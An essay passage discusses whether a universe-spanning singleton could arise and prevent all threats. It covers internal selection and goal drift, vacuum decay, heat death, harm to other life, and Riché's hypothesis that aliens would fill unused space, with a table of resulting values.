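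The reply seems to combine two kinds of pressure, difficulty and selection. Repairing a billion star systems is hard whether or not anyone else exists, and an order that does it badly will suffer for it. Selection, however, requires different types that spread at different rates. If a sole power wastes a tenth of its energy on paperclips, it has that much less for repairs, but no competitor gains the territory it neglects. It can also use intelligence for repairs without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

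Selection can still happen within the singleton, among the descendants that the post mentions. If some settlements can change their aims and spread faster than the rest, the singleton faces the same competition as before, but among its own members. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the singleton can make its colonists and machines faithful copies, which Finnveden and colleagues think is possible. The post's author doubts this because real neural networks are messy physical systems that can't perfectly protect their goals from drift. But the post doesn't estimate how fast these goals would drift, or show that error correction and careful checking would fail.

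The fitter types needn't be intelligent either. One commenter on the post notes that ants are enormously successful and suggests that small, fast-copying agents that steal useful mechanisms from one another might beat very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is reassuring only if the singleton notices such agents, and in a territory billions of light years across, simple machines could multiply for a long time before anyone able to stop them found out.

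Isolation would eventually weaken selection too. While groups of galaxies could still reach one another, a fast-growing faction in one group might take over neighbouring groups, but afterwards it could take over only its own. Groups with fragile institutions might collapse while sturdier ones survived, but the survivors could never move into the empty space.

The author concedes that if a singleton locks in a narrow goal before any relevant selection can act, the argument becomes "much less comforting", even if it is correct about the long run. This is the relevant case here, because an order would probably fix its aims before it sent out its first ships.

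### Threats that no order could prevent

An order with no outsiders within reach comes closest to meeting Bostrom's requirement that a singleton be able to prevent "any threats". But it could not stop the universal inevitable threats that Technically Exists describes, which destroy every agency no matter what it does.

According to the blog, the definition also implies that no agency can cause a universal inevitable threat, because an agency that caused it could have chosen not to, which would make the threat avoidable for at least that agency. Vacuum decay could therefore count only if it began naturally, not if a careless physicist set it off.

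A universe-wide order has some protection even against natural vacuum decay, because a bubble of decay travels no faster than light and so cannot reach everywhere. A bubble that starts 10 billion light years away on one side of Earth can never reach a galaxy 10 billion light years away on the other. One that starts at Earth a billion years after the first ships have left will stop about a billion light years short of the edge of the region those ships can reach. In the era of isolation, each bubble can destroy only one group of galaxies. Stone's argument that vacuum decay could end a civilisation of any size therefore needs some qualification. But if decay has a constant chance of starting everywhere, bubbles will eventually destroy every group, so spreading out only delays the civilisation's end.

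Heat death allows no such escape in the standard model. After about 1.4 trillion years, according to Ord, the temperature of the universe will stop falling, so waiting longer will no longer make computing cheaper. A group of galaxies has a finite amount of matter, so it can do only a finite amount of computing after that. Some schemes for living forever use structures that grow without limit, but nothing that drifts more than 17.3 billion light years away can ever come back, so no structure can hold together beyond that size. (This limit doesn't factor out expansion.)

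The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilisation will eventually end if the standard model is right, and that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe. They leave open the possibility that strong gravity could let life or information pass into a "baby universe". If any agency could do that, heat death would not be inevitable for everyone, and a singleton's failure to find this escape route would count against it.

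A singleton might not know which threats it faced. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) lists more than a dozen rival models of how the universe will develop, including the big crunch, the big rip and the big splat, and says that most are dead ends for life. *Forecast for the Next Eon* warns that observers may be unable to tell which fate awaits them until some critical time. It imagines a civilisation whose universe is so close to the border between two models that measurements can't show which one is true. Most of the civilisation's theorists favour the model with better prospects for survival, but they may be wrong.

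In that case, no order could literally prevent "any threats." Limiting the phrase to threats that somebody could avert saves the definition but makes it hard to apply, because we may not know which threats those are. It may help to separate the two things that Bostrom says a singleton can protect, its existence and its supremacy. Heat death would end an order's existence, but nobody would take its place, so the order could remain supreme until then.

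### Losing neighbours, refuges and other life

Bostrom's warning about having all the eggs in one basket applies most strongly to this kind of singleton. A bad government of one planet might eventually meet a better civilisation or lose a war to one, and its victims might escape to another star. A universe-wide singleton by definition leaves no room for such a civilisation or refuge, except perhaps at its edge.

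A singleton this large also has no replacement. If humanity dies out on Earth, another species might evolve there, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. But if a universe-wide singleton collapses after using up its stars, it may leave little for anyone to start again with.

The greatest harm from this expansion may be to life that was already there. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, an incoming replicator looks for a star with planets to take apart, which would kill anything living on them. A civilisation could give its probes different instructions. Ord suggests that a civilisation might turn from settlement to exploration and stewardship if it found the universe full of simple life, and might prefer to exchange ideas if it found other intelligent life.

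If life is rare, the order could spare it by giving up very few stars, for example one in a million. But a spared planet may one day produce a rival inside the order's territory. The order could watch the planet and step in if its inhabitants built dangerous weapons, or invite them to join, or prevent intelligence from evolving there at all. Under either of the first two options, the newcomers would never be fully independent.

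An order could also displace future civilisations without harming anything alive today. Most stars will outlast the sun, and in Hanson and colleagues' model many of their planets could produce advanced life later if nobody took them first. Using those stars now would prevent this. Whether that wrongs anyone is an ethical question, but it would be odd to count the order's own future inhabitants as a benefit and give no weight to those who would otherwise have lived there.

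### If others would fill the space anyway

How much good an order does by filling space depends on what would happen otherwise. Maxime Riché proposes the *Civ-Saturation Hypothesis* in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). Under this hypothesis, people should make decisions assuming that spacefaring civilisations will claim most of the resources humanity could have had, even if humanity never leaves Earth. A follow-up, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates the share at 84%.

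This isn't the same as an 84% chance that aliens exist. Riché's case relies on evidential decision theory, under which people should judge an action by what they should expect to be true if they take it. In a very large universe, someone may have exact copies elsewhere who will make the same choice, so on this view the person should count the effects of all the copies' choices. There are more copies where civilisations are common.

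A toy example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose two universes are equally likely. One contains a single copy of humanity, and nobody else would use the resources it gave up. The other contains 100 copies, and others would take 90% of what each gave up. Someone who counts only one civilisation expects others to take 45% of what it gives up on average, while someone who counts all the copies gives the crowded universe 100 times the weight and expects 89%. Anyone who rejects counting all the copies has much less reason to accept Riché's estimate.

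If others would fill a share $s$ of the space, the value an order adds by taking it is

$$R\,(u_h-s\,u_a)$$

where $R$ is the amount of resources, $u_h$ the value the order produces from each unit, and $u_a$ the value the others would have produced. The table uses Riché's 84% and, for illustration, several guesses about the others.

| Value the others would produce per unit, compared with the order | Value added by taking the space, compared with taking empty space |
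|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Half as much | 58% |
| The same | 16% |
| 1.19 times as much | About zero |
| Twice as much | −68% |
| Half as much, but harmful | 142% |

Riché calls the third row the *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis*, and its combination with Civ-Saturation the *Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. If both hold, ensuring that humanity settles space matters much less than improving what it does there. Preventing extinction would then be a lower priority, though people alive today would still have ordinary reasons to avoid it. The combination would also favour some unusual precautions, such as giving early AI systems a goal of not settling space, so that a system with otherwise bad goals would leave space for others to settle.

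There is very little evidence about how alien values compare with human ones. Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien species, but adds that a future full of human-like minds might contain more of what humans recognise as suffering. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that settlement by aliens, another species from Earth or uncontrolled AI may well be worse than settlement by humanity's descendants. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that any such comparison is based on a single species, humans, who have extended their moral concern over time but have also committed genocide and invented factory farming.

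A commenter raises a different problem with Riché's comparison. If people's work could make humanity's future much better or much worse, it isn't clear which version of that future to treat as equal to the aliens'. Riché replies that this matters little as long as people's efforts change the future's expected value by less than about 1%, but accepts that it could matter a great deal to whoever chose the values of the first superintelligence. The founders of a singleton would be in roughly that position.

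People also disagree about whether aliens would settle the space if humanity didn't. MacAskill writes that someone could reasonably put the chance at 90% that aliens would settle the star systems humanity would otherwise have settled. Ord replied that humanity is more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he finds the alternative quite plausible. If Ord is right, the space would probably stay empty without humanity, and most of the value of filling it would remain.

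The hypothesis also affects whether a universe-wide singleton could exist. Civilisations that could take what humanity leaves behind could often also compete for it if humanity tried to take it all. The singleton could then fill the whole region only by defeating them or persuading them to join. Otherwise it would have to share the space and defend its part.
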